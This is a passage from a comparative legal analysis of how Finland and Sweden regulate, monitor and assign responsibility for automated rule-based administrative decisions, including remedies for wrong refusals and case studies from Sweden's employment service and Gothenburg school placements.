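No outside body has to approve or review the system before launch. The draft would have required authorities to send each deployment decision within seven days to the Information Management Board, a state body that oversees parts of the Act. The board could have demanded the underlying documents, inspected the authority's premises and set a deadline for the authority to respond to any serious gaps. The chapter that parliament passed leaves this out, so the checks before launch depend on people inside the authority,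 whose managers may have good reasons to want the system running.

### What published decisions disclose

PRH's six-page decision on the fee begins with the responsible division, the procedure, its legal basis in the Trade Register Act and the starting date. *Automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönottopäätös* (2025), a seven-page decision by the Finnish Forest Centre (Suomen metsäkeskus), covers subsidies for tending young forest and for fertilising trees to keep them healthy. It applies both to the application and to the landowner's later report that the work is complete. The Forest Centre made the decision and began using the procedure on the same day, 25 June 2025.

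Mela (2024), the pension insurer for Finnish farmers, sets out the legal test in section 53 e and states that its procedure for old-age pensions meets it. PRH (2024) automated a type of notification to the trade register only where the case involves no case-by-case consideration, or where it had been possible to assess the relevant circumstances in advance. The statute does not contain this second alternative, and instead requires an official to have assessed those circumstances in the case itself. PRH may only have meant that it had turned a settled practice into a rule, which the law permits. Still, outsiders can notice that its wording is looser than the statute's because PRH had to publish its reasoning.

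The five required items do not include the processing rules. The authority must list the underlying documents but need not attach them, and section 28 d does not require it to disclose test results, the number of cases it expects or its methods for finding errors. From the required items alone, a company that has to pay the fee can learn which provision applies and whom to contact, but not how long the software waited for its answer.

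Official explanations can also mislead. The Legal Register Centre, which collects fines in Finland, says on its web page *Automated decision-making* that its automation follows processing rules "laid down in the Act". The Act defines processing rules and sets requirements for them, but the Centre has to write the rules itself.

### Monitoring and records

After launch, section 28 c requires the authority to monitor the quality and correctness of automated decisions and to manage the risks. If it discovers an error that may affect outcomes, it must act without delay and document the error, its effects and the corrective measures. It must also name a person responsible for this work. Repairing the software does not correct the decisions it has already made, which the authority must correct under separate provisions.

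The authority needs records to find those decisions. For at least five years after deciding a case, it must be able to show which processing rules it used and at which stages a person took part.

In the previous section's invented benefit, the formula read literally gives 500 euros to someone with an income of 600. Suppose the authority first applies that reading, then concludes in March that 400 euros is the maximum. An applicant who asks in September about her February decision needs an answer based on the February rules, because the current ones would produce a different amount. The authority must therefore keep the older version and be able to link her case to it. If the older reading was wrong, the same records help it find everyone else who received too much.

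The draft also required authorities to record which databases and information the software had used. Chapter 6 a omits this requirement, although section 42 of the Finnish Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to note information it takes from personal data registers. Without a record of the data used, an authority could prove that it had applied the right rule but be unable to explain a wrong result.

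### Systems older than the Act

Under the transitional provisions in Suomen säädöskokoelma, authorities had 18 months from 1 May 2023 to approve documentation and make deployment decisions for systems already in use. If they did not, they could not continue to use those systems. Each decision had to note that the system was older than the Act and give its start date, if the authority knew it. The duties to monitor, keep case records and check data applied to older systems only after the 18 months.

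One of PRH's systems had processed changes of address and other contact details since 2 November 2009. It had run for almost 15 years without a decision of this kind when PRH approved it in another *Päätös automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönotosta* (2024), whose file name carries the date 29 October 2024, two days before the deadline.

Documentation written after a system goes live is a weaker check, because whoever writes it can describe what the software already does. In *Automated decision-making*, the pension insurer Varma told its customers that its existing automation complied with the new law without changes, and that it would produce the documentation during the transition period. Varma may have been right, but it reached that conclusion before writing the documents meant to demonstrate it.

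### Sweden's employment service

A Swedish state agency has to base its checks on general duties, such as the duty to investigate each case. A failure at Arbetsförmedlingen, the Public Employment Service, shows what can happen when those checks miss an error.

Unemployed people in its education and training programmes must report monthly on their activities and job search. Kaun and Velkova found in their 2020 survey that software registered and assessed these reports and decided whether support should continue. A missing or late report could lead to a sanction.

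Staff became suspicious when the system did not produce letters they had expected. The agency completed a review in 2018 and found that 10 to 15 per cent of the computer's decisions were probably wrong, as Tom Wills reported for AlgorithmWatch in 2019, citing the public broadcaster SVT. Thousands of people had wrongly lost benefits, and according to the headline, payments had stopped for up to 70,000. It was unclear at the time whether the agency could identify and correct the wrong decisions. The Finnish record duty addresses this problem, at least where the fault lies in a particular version of the rules.

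A case before JO, the Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsman, shows how such a decision could go wrong. The agency twice imposed interim sanctions on a jobseeker for late reports, but dropped both when it established that the reports had arrived on time. Later it wrote to the same person about a possible warning, and again the report had arrived on time but was missing from the system. The rule may have been sound, but the data was wrong. This error and the missing letters may have had different causes.

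On 23 January 2019 the agency stopped automatically issuing interim sanctions for late reports and began sending a letter first. The jobseeker could then point out the mistake before losing any money. Before launching such a system in Finland, an authority would have had to describe how it hears people, which should have raised the question of hearing jobseekers earlier.

The agency also had fewer people to notice errors. According to Kaun and Velkova, budget cuts of about 2.9 billion kronor in 2019 led to 1,700 redundancies and increased the need to automate.

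### The 2020 audit

*Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), by Sweden's National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen), provides the most thorough evidence on how Swedish agencies check automated decisions. Its survey covered 13 agencies, which made about 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Software made 121 million of them with no official involved, and none of the agencies used AI to make the decisions. The auditors also used interviews and internal documents to examine one type of decision at each of three agencies.

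| Decision and agency | Decisions in 2019 | Fully automated | Later checks of fully automated decisions, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental benefit, Försäkringskassan | 3.3 million | 56% | none since June 2020, targeted checks planned |
| Income tax for individuals, Skatteverket | 6.7 million | about 90% (including sole traders) | small random sample, without returns that taxpayers had approved unchanged |
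| Learner's permits for driving, Transportstyrelsen | 353,000 | 56% | none since 2018 |

The gains were clearest for parental benefit, which Försäkringskassan automated in January 2014. The benefit's administrative costs were 23 per cent lower in 2019 than in 2013, and the cost per decision fell from 269 to 197 kronor. The share of parents who got a decision within 30 days rose from 88 to 94 per cent. Skatteverket's costs for individual tax returns halved between 2012 and 2019, but automation can hardly explain this because the software dates from the 1980s. Riksrevisionen attributed the fall partly to staff moving to other work and to changes in internal accounting. Learner's permits had no comparable figures from before automation. Ten of the 13 agencies believed that automation had made treatment more equal, but the auditors found no analysis that measured this.

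The three agencies tested their software thoroughly, and none had found a programming error in the procedures that the auditors examined. The agencies treated the lack of errors as a reason not to look further. Transportstyrelsen used to check samples of fully automated permits but stopped in 2018 because it had never found a mistake. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the samples. If one permit in a hundred were wrong, a random sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At that error rate, almost 2,000 of the roughly 198,000 fully automated decisions a year would be wrong.

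Testing also misses errors in what people report, because software can work properly and still pay the wrong amount if the information it has is wrong. In 2016, Försäkringskassan checked 1,000 randomly chosen parental benefit cases and found errors in 10 per cent of them, affecting 2 per cent of the days paid. A known risk was that parents claimed benefit for days they worked. Six years after automation, the agency had still not introduced permanent random or risk-based checks for this benefit. It began examining another 10,000 cases in September 2019 and planned to finish by April 2020, but had still not finished in October.

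Volume monitoring, which is how Arbetsförmedlingen noticed its missing letters, was the most common check in the survey. It can detect faults that change the number of decisions or letters, but not those that affect only their content. Twelve of the 13 agencies had found incorrect decisions in their automated processes. Almost as many agencies had learned of these errors from the public or caseworkers as from their own follow-up.

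Caseworkers did not always act as a safeguard either. At Försäkringskassan, they were supposed to deal only with the problem the system had flagged. If they suspected another error, they had to leave it to the automatic checks, even where the agency had programmed no check for it. At Skatteverket, caseworkers sometimes skipped checks the system had assigned to them. So although Finnish law requires a record that a person took part in a case, that record does not show how much the person examined.

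Records were a problem in Sweden too. Försäkringskassan's lawyers reviewed automated decisions on temporary parental benefit, which parents can claim when a child is ill. The software had collected a lot of information, but the case files contained so little of it that the lawyers could not fully judge whether the investigation had been sufficient. The agency then began to develop a common standard for documentation.

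The Swedish National Audit Office's English summary, *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), describes agencies' follow-up on whether automated decisions were correct as "far too limited". The auditors did not conclude that the agencies should automate less, and they recommended that Transportstyrelsen consider automating more decisions on learner's permits.

Finnish law would make some of these practices hard to defend, since section 28 c expressly requires monitoring of the decisions as well as the software. But the section sets no sample size or frequency, so a Finnish authority could decide that very few checks are enough.

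### What has changed since the audit

In Finland, the criticism led to legislation because it concerned legality. Overseers had found that Kela's automation, like the Tax Administration's, lacked the necessary legal basis, according to a parliamentary committee report. In Sweden, Riksrevisionen did not examine whether agencies had a legal basis for their automated decisions, and it addressed its recommendations to the government and the agencies, not to parliament as lawmaker.

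An opposition member of parliament asked the Swedish minister for social insurance how he would ensure that Försäkringskassan followed the recommendations. The minister replied that correct payments were very important to the government (Socialdepartementet, *Automatiserat beslutsfattande och beivrande av fusk*, 2020). The government sent parliament its formal response to the audit on 25 February 2021 (Riksdagen, 2021).

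Sweden has not followed Finland in passing a general law on testing, monitoring or case records for automated decisions. The 2022 amendment for municipalities dealt with the power to delegate decisions to software. Since January 2024 a new agency, Utbetalningsmyndigheten, has looked for incorrect payments across the welfare systems. It may catch some of the false or mistaken claims that automated checks miss, but the other agencies still need to check their own decisions.

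## Who answers for an automated decision

Section 118 of Finland's constitution makes civil servants personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. Anyone whose rights an official violates, or who suffers a loss through an unlawful act or omission, may demand that the official be punished and that the official or the public body pay damages. When several people share a decision, board members answer for decisions they supported, and officials who present a case to the decision-maker answer for the outcome unless they record an objection. At least one person should therefore be answerable for every administrative decision.

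Mattfolk's 2022 law thesis on breach of official duty, *Virkavelvollisuuden rikkominen automatisoidussa hallintopäätöksenteossa*, put the number of automated decisions at the Finnish Tax Administration at about 14.5 million a year. No civil servant makes the decision in these cases. Siivonen, in a thesis written after the 2023 reform, described the resulting dilemma. An official who cannot influence the outcome of an individual case cannot answer for its lawfulness, but it would also be unacceptable for the constitutional rule on official accountability to lose its meaning.

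Treating the agency's director as the maker of every automated decision would make the director responsible in name only. Criminal law punishes people for their own intent or carelessness, and a director who had formally made 14.5 million decisions could not have examined them.

### Named people in place of a decision-maker

The 2023 reform instead attaches responsibility to the duties in chapter 6 a of the Information Management Act. The authority has to name the people who approve the rules, assure quality, monitor errors and decide on deployment. A civil servant who neglects one of these tasks breaches an official duty like any other, so section 118 applies to what that person did or failed to do. Civil servants answer for faults in the procedure, but nobody answers for the refusal of a particular application as such.

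The Government's bill would have required authorities to identify everyone who took part in development. The chapter published in Suomen säädöskokoelma, Finland's statute book, requires fewer names and does not require different people to fill the roles. In a small authority, the lawyer who approves the rules could therefore also decide on deployment, relying on their own check.

Many people who build and test public software are not civil servants. Finnish public bodies appoint some staff to an office under public law and hire others on ordinary employment contracts. The Criminal Code's provisions on breach of official duty cover civil servants and others who exercise public power, and it is doubtful whether someone who tests software exercises public power. Section 28 g removes this doubt by applying the criminal liability of civil servants to a public body's employees in an authority's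 service when they carry out duties under the chapter. The only exception is the penalty of removal from office, which would be meaningless for someone who holds no office.

Section 28 g does not cover a private software supplier's staff. If a consultancy writes a faulty program, the authority may have a claim under the contract, but the person most at risk of prosecution is whoever in the authority was supposed to check the work. Private organisations that perform public tasks, such as pension insurers, must also follow the chapter, but their staff are not employees of a public body, so the staff's liability depends on other legislation.

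For systems older than the Act, most of these roles became compulsory only in November 2024. If PRH's old software had processed a change of address wrongly in 2015, no named person would have been in charge of monitoring it, and anyone trying to establish who was responsible would have had to rely on the general duties of civil servants.

### One wrong refusal

The invented benefit from earlier pays 400 − 0.5 × (income − 800) euros a month. A woman's monthly income falls from 1,600 to 1,000 euros in May, and she applies in June. She should receive 300 euros a month, but the software uses her old income, calculates a benefit of zero and rejects her application.

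To get the money, she only has to request rectification and show that the decision is wrong. Punishing an official requires much more. Under chapter 40 of the Finnish Criminal Code, an official who intentionally breaches a duty laid down in law risks a fine or up to a year in prison. The penalty for a careless breach is a warning or a fine. Neither offence covers a breach that is petty as a whole, considering the harm it did. The prosecutor has to find an individual who had a duty and breached it. Who that is depends on why the software used the old income.

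| Why the software used the old income | Who might answer | What the prosecutor would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The documented rule used last year's income, but the statute refers to current income | The person who approved the documentation | The rule was unlawful, and a careful check against the statute would have revealed it |
| The rule was right, but the program picked the oldest salary report | The person in charge of quality assurance | Reasonable testing would have found the fault |
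| Refused applicants had described the fault in March, but the authority did not repair it until November | The person in charge of monitoring and errors | The person knew of the fault, or should have, and could have acted sooner |
| A test report described the fault, but the authority launched the system anyway | The person who made the deployment decision | The person knew of the report or was careless in not reading it |
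| New salary data reached the system two months late | The person responsible for the quality of the data | The risk was foreseeable, and the person failed to arrange a suitable check |
| An official assessed her income and typed in the wrong figure | That official | The official was careless, as in a manual case |

The approver can often argue that the statute was unclear. A defensible interpretation is not a breach of duty just because a court later prefers another one. In the example, the approver would risk liability only if the statute was clear that current income counts.

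Quality assurance is harder to judge. If the fault affects one applicant in a thousand and the authority tested the software on 300 randomly chosen applications, the chance of meeting the fault at least once is only about 26 per cent (1 − 0.999^300). Missing it would be more bad luck than carelessness. But a change of income is an obvious thing to test in an income-related benefit, and it would be hard to excuse a tester who never tried it. The court would have to decide what a careful tester does, with no statutory standard to guide it.

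Several people may also have been slightly careless. For example, the approver might overlook an ambiguous sentence, the tester might rely on the approver, and the manager who decides to deploy the system might rely on both. A court cannot combine their small failings into one offence. Scholars call this the problem of many hands. The Finnish list of roles reduces the problem by showing who should have done what, but it does not establish whether anyone's share of the fault is large enough to punish.

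In Finland, the limitation period for most breaches of official duty is five years, normally counted from the act. If a lawyer approves a faulty rule in 2025 and nobody notices until 2031, the lawyer probably can't be prosecuted for the approval, even though the authority must still keep the document with the lawyer's name on it. More recent failures in monitoring could still lead to charges.

Damages are easier to obtain than a conviction. If the refusal caused the woman to pay late fees on her rent, she can claim them from the authority without identifying the careless person. She must show that the authority's work fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused the loss, and she usually cannot recover a loss she could have avoided by challenging the decision in time. Officials seldom have to pay personally, because Finnish tort law exempts them from liability for slight negligence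 and lets courts reduce what they owe for anything worse.

### Responsibility in Sweden

The Instrument of Government, Sweden's main constitutional law, has no counterpart to section 118 of Finland's constitution. An automated decision is the decision of the authority that issued it, and the management of a state agency answers to the government for running the agency lawfully. Swedish officials once had broad criminal liability similar to that of Finnish officials, but a reform that took effect in 1976 abolished much of it and left ordinary failings mainly to employers.

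Individuals can still commit misconduct in office, *tjänstefel*, if they intentionally or carelessly neglect their duties in connection with the exercise of public authority. Minor cases are exempt. Refusing a benefit is clearly an exercise of public authority, but writing or testing the software two years earlier is harder to classify. The offence covers preparatory steps closely linked to a decision, and a rule that determines thousands of refusals seems closely linked to each one. A programmer could reply that the work was technical and did not concern any particular applicant. In Finland, section 28 g and the list of duties in chapter 6 a largely settle that argument in advance.

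Disciplinary measures do not require that the employee was exercising public authority. A state employer can give a warning or deduct pay when an employee neglects their duties, provided it notifies the employee of the accusation in writing within two years of the act. Software faults can go unnoticed for a long time, and if one is discovered after the two years, the employer can no longer discipline anyone for it. For municipal employees, collective agreements govern discipline instead.

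The Swedish state or municipality must also pay damages for losses, including purely financial ones, that it causes through fault or neglect in exercising public authority. As in Finland, the claimant need not name the person at fault. A wrong decision alone does not entitle the claimant to damages, because the law also requires that someone in the organisation was careless. If a jobseeker lost support because the employment service's system had no record of reports that arrived on time, the missing reports would be good evidence of neglect. The agency can pay the withheld support by correcting its decision, so the claim would concern the consequences, such as interest on a loan. The Chancellor of Justice handles many claims against the Swedish state and can settle them without a court.

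Under this arrangement, an injured person has someone to claim compensation from even if no one can reconstruct how the error arose. But Swedish agencies have no general duty to decide beforehand who will look for errors, though the 2020 audit recommended that they do so.

### Has anyone been held responsible?

There is no well-known case in Finland or Sweden of an official being convicted or disciplined, or of damages being awarded, over an automated decision. The best-documented failures ended in criticism or repairs. The Finnish Deputy Ombudsman investigated errors in automated taxation that affected thousands of taxpayers and criticized the Tax Administration's procedure. Sweden's employment service changed its procedure after wrongly stopping payments on a large scale.

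These rules may have been used without producing well-known cases, because employers do not publicise warnings and small compensation claims attract little attention. Finland's system of named roles is also too recent to have produced many cases. But the lack of cases also fits older practice in Finland, where the overseers of legality usually criticise the authority rather than a single official, even though the constitution emphasises personal responsibility. If prosecutions remain this rare, the Finnish rules will work mainly by making people careful when they sign.

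### Fear of sanctions and the reporting of errors

People who are careful because they fear punishment may also keep quiet about mistakes. Hirvonen, a Finnish legal scholar, draws on safety research to raise this objection to Finland's model. Safety research is the study of how accidents happen in fields such as aviation, railways and medicine. Sidney Dekker, a leading researcher in the field, argues that punishing human error does not prevent accidents. Accidents usually have many causes, each of them necessary, and prosecuting the person closest to the failure leaves the other causes in place. It also makes colleagues keep quiet. Jeffcott and colleagues found that a culture of blame in British train companies made front-line staff reluctant to report incidents to their superiors, and that nearly all operational staff wanted a confidential reporting system.

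Under the Finnish duty to document faults in automated decisions, an honest report can incriminate the person who writes it. If a fault began in February and the person in charge of errors finds it in September, the report is also evidence of seven months of poor monitoring. Someone who checks few cases finds few faults and has less to report, although checking too few can itself be a breach of duty.

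Safety researchers propose a "just culture", in which people can report mistakes without punishment but are still held responsible if they acted very badly. EU law has adopted this approach for civil aviation. It protects staff who report an incident from reprisals, except in cases of wilful misconduct or manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk.

Hirvonen accepts much of the reply to this objection. Public power differs from air travel because personal responsibility is part of what makes it legitimate. The Finnish duties also protect officials, because testers who know exactly what the job requires can show that they did it. Safety research also values clear duties. Hirvonen therefore sees no real contradiction between the two approaches as long as only serious acts lead to criminal liability. He suggests adjusting the threshold for punishment if necessary.

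Finland sets a lower threshold, under which ordinary carelessness is enough for a conviction if the breach is not petty. A small software mistake can harm so many people that it no longer looks petty. In aviation, someone who reported the same degree of carelessness would be protected. Finnish lawmakers could close this gap and still keep named roles by exempting people who promptly report their own mistakes, except in cases of gross negligence.

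It is unclear how much fear of punishment matters in practice. Swedish officials run a smaller risk of prosecution than Finnish ones, yet the agencies in the 2020 audit checked too little, and there was no sign that fear was the reason. Protecting people who report errors does little good if nobody looks for errors. Finnish law addresses this by requiring that someone be appointed to look for them.

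### The proposal to amend the constitution

EK, the Confederation of Finnish Industries, called in October 2026 for a constitutional amendment to allow automated decision-making and spread supervision and responsibility more widely over senior officials and organisations. This was reported in *EK* (2026), an article in Demokraatti, a magazine with roots in the Social Democratic labour movement. Juho Mäki-Lohiluoma, EK's director for company legislation, said in its press release that the present rules restrict the use of AI systems entirely unnecessarily. EK expects the change to reduce bureaucracy and raise productivity. In May, in its goals for the next government, EK (2026) had asked for an "AI first" principle in public services and the removal of legal obstacles to AI, for instance in permit procedures, but had not mentioned the constitution. In June, Teknologiateollisuus (2026), the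 federation of Finland's technology industry, called for modernising the legal basis of authorities' work and gave official liability as an example.

Demokraatti also writes, without quoting EK, that the law does not let AI "make" even pre-programmed routine decisions. But the 2023 law expressly permits automated decisions under written rules. According to the Constitutional Law Committee's opinion on the bill (Perustuslakivaliokunta, *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 81/2022 vp*), the Government had assessed the bill against section 118 and other provisions and concluded that parliament could pass it as ordinary legislation, which parliament did. EK's amendment is therefore unnecessary for the tax assessments and benefit decisions that software already makes.

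Ordinary Finnish legislation currently excludes trained models through its definition of processing rules, which parliament could change by a simple majority. If it did, section 118 of the constitution would probably become the main obstacle, because it would be unfair to punish a lawyer for approving a model when nobody could read the grounds for its decisions.

Part of EK's proposal is possible today. Authorities can give senior managers the roles in chapter 6 a, and a director general can make the deployment decision personally. But Finland has no way to punish the authority itself, because the Criminal Code exempts offences committed in the exercise of public power from corporate fines. There is a good argument for collective responsibility when an error results from understaffing or a rushed launch, since a tester controls neither. However, a fine on a state agency would move money from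 one public budget to another, and managers who did not have to answer personally might not fear it much. Spreading responsibility over management would be an improvement only if the amendment still required the authority to name the managers.

In Demokraatti's *Tekoäly ei ole oikotie säästöihin* (2026), Johannes Mikkonen of the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki says that the public sector's power and responsibility cannot be automated. He was presenting a report on the costs of AI, not replying to EK, but his view of responsibility differs from EK's, and the report also challenges EK's economic argument. It found that AI and automation speed up routine tasks but create new kinds of work and new costs, and that they have not brought the public sector quick savings. Sweden did save money on parental benefit, but over six years, which supports the report's finding that savings are not quick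 more than its general scepticism.

The Deputy Ombudsman is already examining who answers for computer-made decisions in the municipality of Humppila, as Demokraatti's *Tutkinta käyntiin* (2026) reported. A constitutional amendment would take much longer. Normally one parliament approves the text by a simple majority, and the next parliament must confirm it by two thirds of the votes. If the government formed after the April 2027 election proposes the amendment, parliament could not confirm it until after the election due in 2031, unless it declared the matter urgent by five sixths of the votes.

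## Notice, reasons and review by a human

Prosecution and damages do little for someone who only wants a wrong refusal changed. In the previous section's example, a woman's income fell from 1,600 to 1,000 euros a month in May, but the software used the old figure and refused her a benefit of 300 euros a month. To get the money, she has to notice the mistake and then reach a person who can correct it.

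### The refusal letter in Finland

Under section 53 g of the Finnish Administrative Procedure Act, the authority must state in the decision that software settled the case and where the person concerned can read the deployment decision. According to the 2022 bill to the Eduskunta, a specific web address is enough, but people should also be able to get the deployment decision without going online. Language may also be an obstacle. PRH, for example, explains its automation in English but has published a deployment decision only in Finnish and Swedish.

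An ordinary Finnish decision names a person who can answer questions about it. Under section 53 g, an automated decision need not do so, because there may be no particular official to name in advance. The authority must still give contact details, and according to the bill it should direct the recipient to someone who can answer questions about both the substance and the procedure.

She learns from the notice that software made the decision, and she should learn from the reasons why it refused. Section 45 of the Act, in Finlex's English version, *Administrative law* (2003), requires the authority to state which facts influenced the decision and which provisions it applied. If the letter said only that she did not meet the income condition, she might assume that the authority was right. If it gave her income as 1,600 euros and showed the calculation, 400 − 0.5 × (1,600 − 800) = 0, she would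 see the error at once. Only the second letter properly meets section 45, because the income figure decided the case.

Rule-based software can easily produce such a letter, since it already has the figure and the formula. The risk is that it will instead send a standard text that lists every condition for the benefit and leaves the applicant to guess which one she failed.

She should also have had a chance to see the figure earlier. Section 34 generally requires the authority to hear a party before it decides, including on information that may affect the outcome. The authority may skip the hearing if it is clearly unnecessary, but that is hard to argue when it refuses a benefit because of an income figure the applicant did not supply.

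Some cases end without a written decision, for example when an authority makes a register entry exactly as the person requested. By the end of such a case, the authority must tell the person that the case was decided automatically, where to find the deployment decision and what information the outcome was based on. This last requirement goes beyond the GDPR's general duty to inform, which covers the types and sources of data but does not require an authority to send the actual data behind each decision.

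### The request for rectification

The woman has 30 days from the day she receives the decision to request rectification. The law presumes that an ordinary letter arrives on the seventh day after posting, so if the authority posts the refusal on 1 July, she normally has until 7 August. She writes to the authority, identifies the decision and says what she wants changed and why. A payslip and a sentence about her new income should be enough.

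The authority must deal with the request urgently. It can change the decision, annul it or reject the request, and it must give reasons for its answer even where section 45 would have let it omit them from the original decision. If it rejects the request, she can appeal to an administrative court. Tax and social insurance have their own versions of the procedure. In social insurance, for example, the agency can correct its own decision when someone appeals, and the bill treats this as equivalent to rectification.

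Section 53 f makes this free review of the whole decision a condition for automating decisions about natural persons. The bill took its standard for the review from guidelines by the EU's data protection authorities. Under those guidelines, the reviewer must have the power and competence to change the decision and must examine all the relevant data, including anything added by the person the decision concerns.

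An appeal to a court does not meet the condition. Neither does the procedure for correcting errors under sections 50 to 53, because it covers only certain kinds of mistakes.

Section 53 e bars software from deciding the request. According to the bill, this is because such a remedy usually calls for a human examiner, the questions often require judgement, and the reviewer may have to suspend the decision in the meantime. Under the amending act, Finlex's *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023), this ban and section 53 f did not apply to older systems until the 18-month transition period ended.

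The committee that drafted Norway's new administration act was more permissive. It thought software could handle some complaints about wrong facts by running the case again with corrected data, while people would deal with complaints about the law. That would work well for the woman in the example, since software could replace 1,600 with 1,000 and award 300 euros within seconds. But someone first has to establish that her complaint is only about a wrong figure, and people do not always describe their problem in terms the software is designed to handle. Under the Finnish rule, an official reads the letter to establish what the complaint is about. A special law can allow exceptions, which the bill describes as possible for remedies with narrowly limited grounds.

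Review by an official is much better at correcting wrong facts than wrong rules. For example, an applicant may be refused because the processing rules use last year's income, although the statute refers to current income. The official who reads her request for review works for the authority that approved that rule and probably follows the same guidance. The official may confirm the refusal in good faith, and the applicant would then have to go to court.

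The 30 days also help only if she sees the decision. In December 2025, the Finnish Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee examined a bill on the electronic delivery of tax decisions (*Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 60/2025 vp*, 2025). It objected to assuming that people check an online mailbox in case an authority has written to them. It said the tax authority should be able to deliver a document this way only if the person has given an address for alerts or has been told expressly that no alerts will come without one. The committee also opposed a rule that would resume electronic delivery after a single login for anyone who had opted out. It made both changes a condition for passing the bill as an ordinary law.

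### When software grants the claim

Section 53 f does not apply when software accepts a person's claim and the claim concerns no other party. According to the bill, Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against automated judgements they could not influence, and someone who got what they asked for does not need a human to review the decision.

The exception does not apply if the woman applies for 300 euros and receives 250, because the authority has not accepted her claim. It also does not apply if two separated parents claim a benefit for the same child and one receives it, because the decision affects the other parent. The exception only removes a condition for automation, so the person keeps any right to rectification or appeal that another law gives them.

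The rule is less clear when people apply without naming a sum, as they usually do for income-related benefits. If the woman asks for "the benefit" and the software awards 200 euros instead of 300, the authority could say it had granted her claim. That would defeat the purpose of section 53 f, because she would need review as much as someone who was refused. The safer reading is that she asked for whatever the law entitles her to, so the exception covers only an award of the full amount.

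Errors in granted claims can also cause trouble later. If the software uses too low an income figure, the applicant receives too much and may have to repay the excess. She has no reason to complain at the time, but she might notice the error if the authority showed her the figure. This is a good reason to include the data in every automated decision, not only where section 53 g requires it.

### The same refusal in Sweden

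The Swedish Administrative Procedure Act does not require an authority to state in a decision that software made it. The GDPR requires authorities to tell people about automated decisions covered by Article 22, but they can do this in a general privacy notice. A Swedish applicant may therefore receive a refusal without learning that nobody has looked at her case.

Sweden's duty to give reasons is about as strong as Finland's. Under section 32, a decision must contain a clarifying statement of reasons if it can be expected to affect someone's situation more than insignificantly, unless this is obviously unnecessary. The authority must state which provisions it applied and which circumstances decided the matter. It may leave the reasons out in some cases, such as when a decision is too urgent, but should then supply them afterwards if the person needs them to protect their rights. So a Swedish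 authority would also have to tell the woman that it had counted her income as 1,600 euros.

Two sections of the Act deal with wrong decisions:

- Section 37 says that an authority *may* change its own decision if it considers the decision wrong, because of new circumstances or for any other reason. It may change a favourable decision to the person's disadvantage only on limited grounds, for instance if the person gave false information.
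- Section 38 says that it *must* change a decision that it considers obviously wrong in an important respect, if it can do so quickly and simply and without disadvantage to any private party.

Section 38 would almost certainly require the authority to correct its decision against the woman once it had a payslip. In one way this is better for her than the Finnish rules, because the Swedish duty does not depend on an appeal and she can rely on it even after missing the appeal deadline. If she missed the Finnish deadline, she could ask the authority to correct the error under section 50 within five years of the decision, but the authority would not have to do so, and she could not appeal if it declined. Finnish authorities must correct only obvious slips, such as typing and calculation errors, and not even those if the result would be unreasonable for the person.

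In Sweden the general remedy is an appeal to an administrative court under section 40. The appellant must send the appeal to the authority within three weeks of receiving the decision. The authority checks whether section 38 obliges it to change the decision and, if not, forwards the case to the court. In sectors such as tax and social insurance, people can ask the agency to reconsider. In other sectors, the judge may be the first human to consider the case.

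### What EU law adds

Since the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on credit scoring, the safeguards in Article 22(3) of the GDPR have in effect applied to automated decisions under national law too. A person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. In Finland, the request for rectification already combines these rights. In Sweden, Article 22 matters most where sector legislation does not provide for reconsideration. The woman could rely directly on the GDPR and write to the authority to demand that an official review the refusal. The authority would have to respond free of charge, normally within a month, and she could complain to the data protection authority if it refused. In the Finland chapter of a 2024 report for the Nordic Council of Ministers, Heikkonen, Koivisto and Koulu conclude that Article 22 requires a human official to be able to reconsider the decision,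 which limits how far countries can automate the remedies. If so, a Swedish authority that let software do the check under section 38 would still owe her a human review on request, but she would have to know that the refusal was automated to request one.

She also has a right under Article 15 of the GDPR to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. In February 2025, in an Austrian case about a credit check, the Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. It may help to explain how different data would have changed the result. This is easy with the invented benefit: at an income of 1,000 euros, she would have received 300.

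French law requires an authority to disclose, on request, the data it used and their source, the parameters of the calculation (with their weights, if possible), and how far the algorithm contributed to the decision. The duty covers individual decisions, not the whole system. Neither the Finnish nor the Swedish administrative procedure act contains a comparable list.

### School placements in Gothenburg

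These remedies failed many families in Gothenburg, which used software to place children in public schools in the spring of 2020. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech seminar* (2022), which announced a talk by the researcher Charlotta Kronblad, the system handled 12,000 placements and put over 1,000 children in schools where they would not have been placed if the city had coded it to follow school law. The Local Government Act did not yet let municipalities delegate decisions to software.

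Under school law, the decisive factors are the family's choice of school and the child's walking distance. Kronblad, writing for the Brussels think tank FEPS, says the city coded the system without using either factor as it should have, probably unintentionally. The software measured distance in a straight line, which is a serious mistake in a city with a wide river through the middle. Suppose a child lives 800 metres from a school on the opposite bank but has to walk five kilometres to reach it by the nearest bridge, while a school on the child's own side is 1.5 kilometres away. The software would favour the school across the river because it is closer in a straight line.

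An individual appeal is a poor remedy for this kind of mistake because a school has a limited number of places. If a child has wrongly received the last one, the city may have to move that child to make room for the one who should have had it. Paying one person the correct benefit, by contrast, takes nothing away from anybody else. To correct all the errors, the city would have had to run the whole allocation again with walking distances before the school year began. It did not, and the city's auditors confirmed the fault only a year later. About 700 children remained at the wrong school.

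One parent took the city to court over the system. The courts required the parent to prove that the system was unlawful, although the parent did not have the code. They did not examine the code themselves, and they found the evidence insufficient. Swedish administrative courts have a duty to see that a case is investigated as its nature requires, so they could have asked the city how the software measured distance. The city could have answered in one sentence, and the judges could have compared that answer with the law without technical expertise.

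Kronblad and colleagues later published a case study of these events. *When justice is blind to algorithms*, a summary by SCDI, the Swedish research centre behind the study, describes how public agencies and the legal system failed to respond to the harm. The researchers conclude that when organisations ignore a system's harmful effects, they help turn it into a black box for which nobody is held accountable, and that this leads to both social and legal injustice.

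One case cannot show how common such behaviour is, but it supports the conclusion that a system can be opaque even when its method is simple. Anybody can understand a straight line on a map, yet the method stayed hidden because the city did not explain it and the courts did not ask about it.

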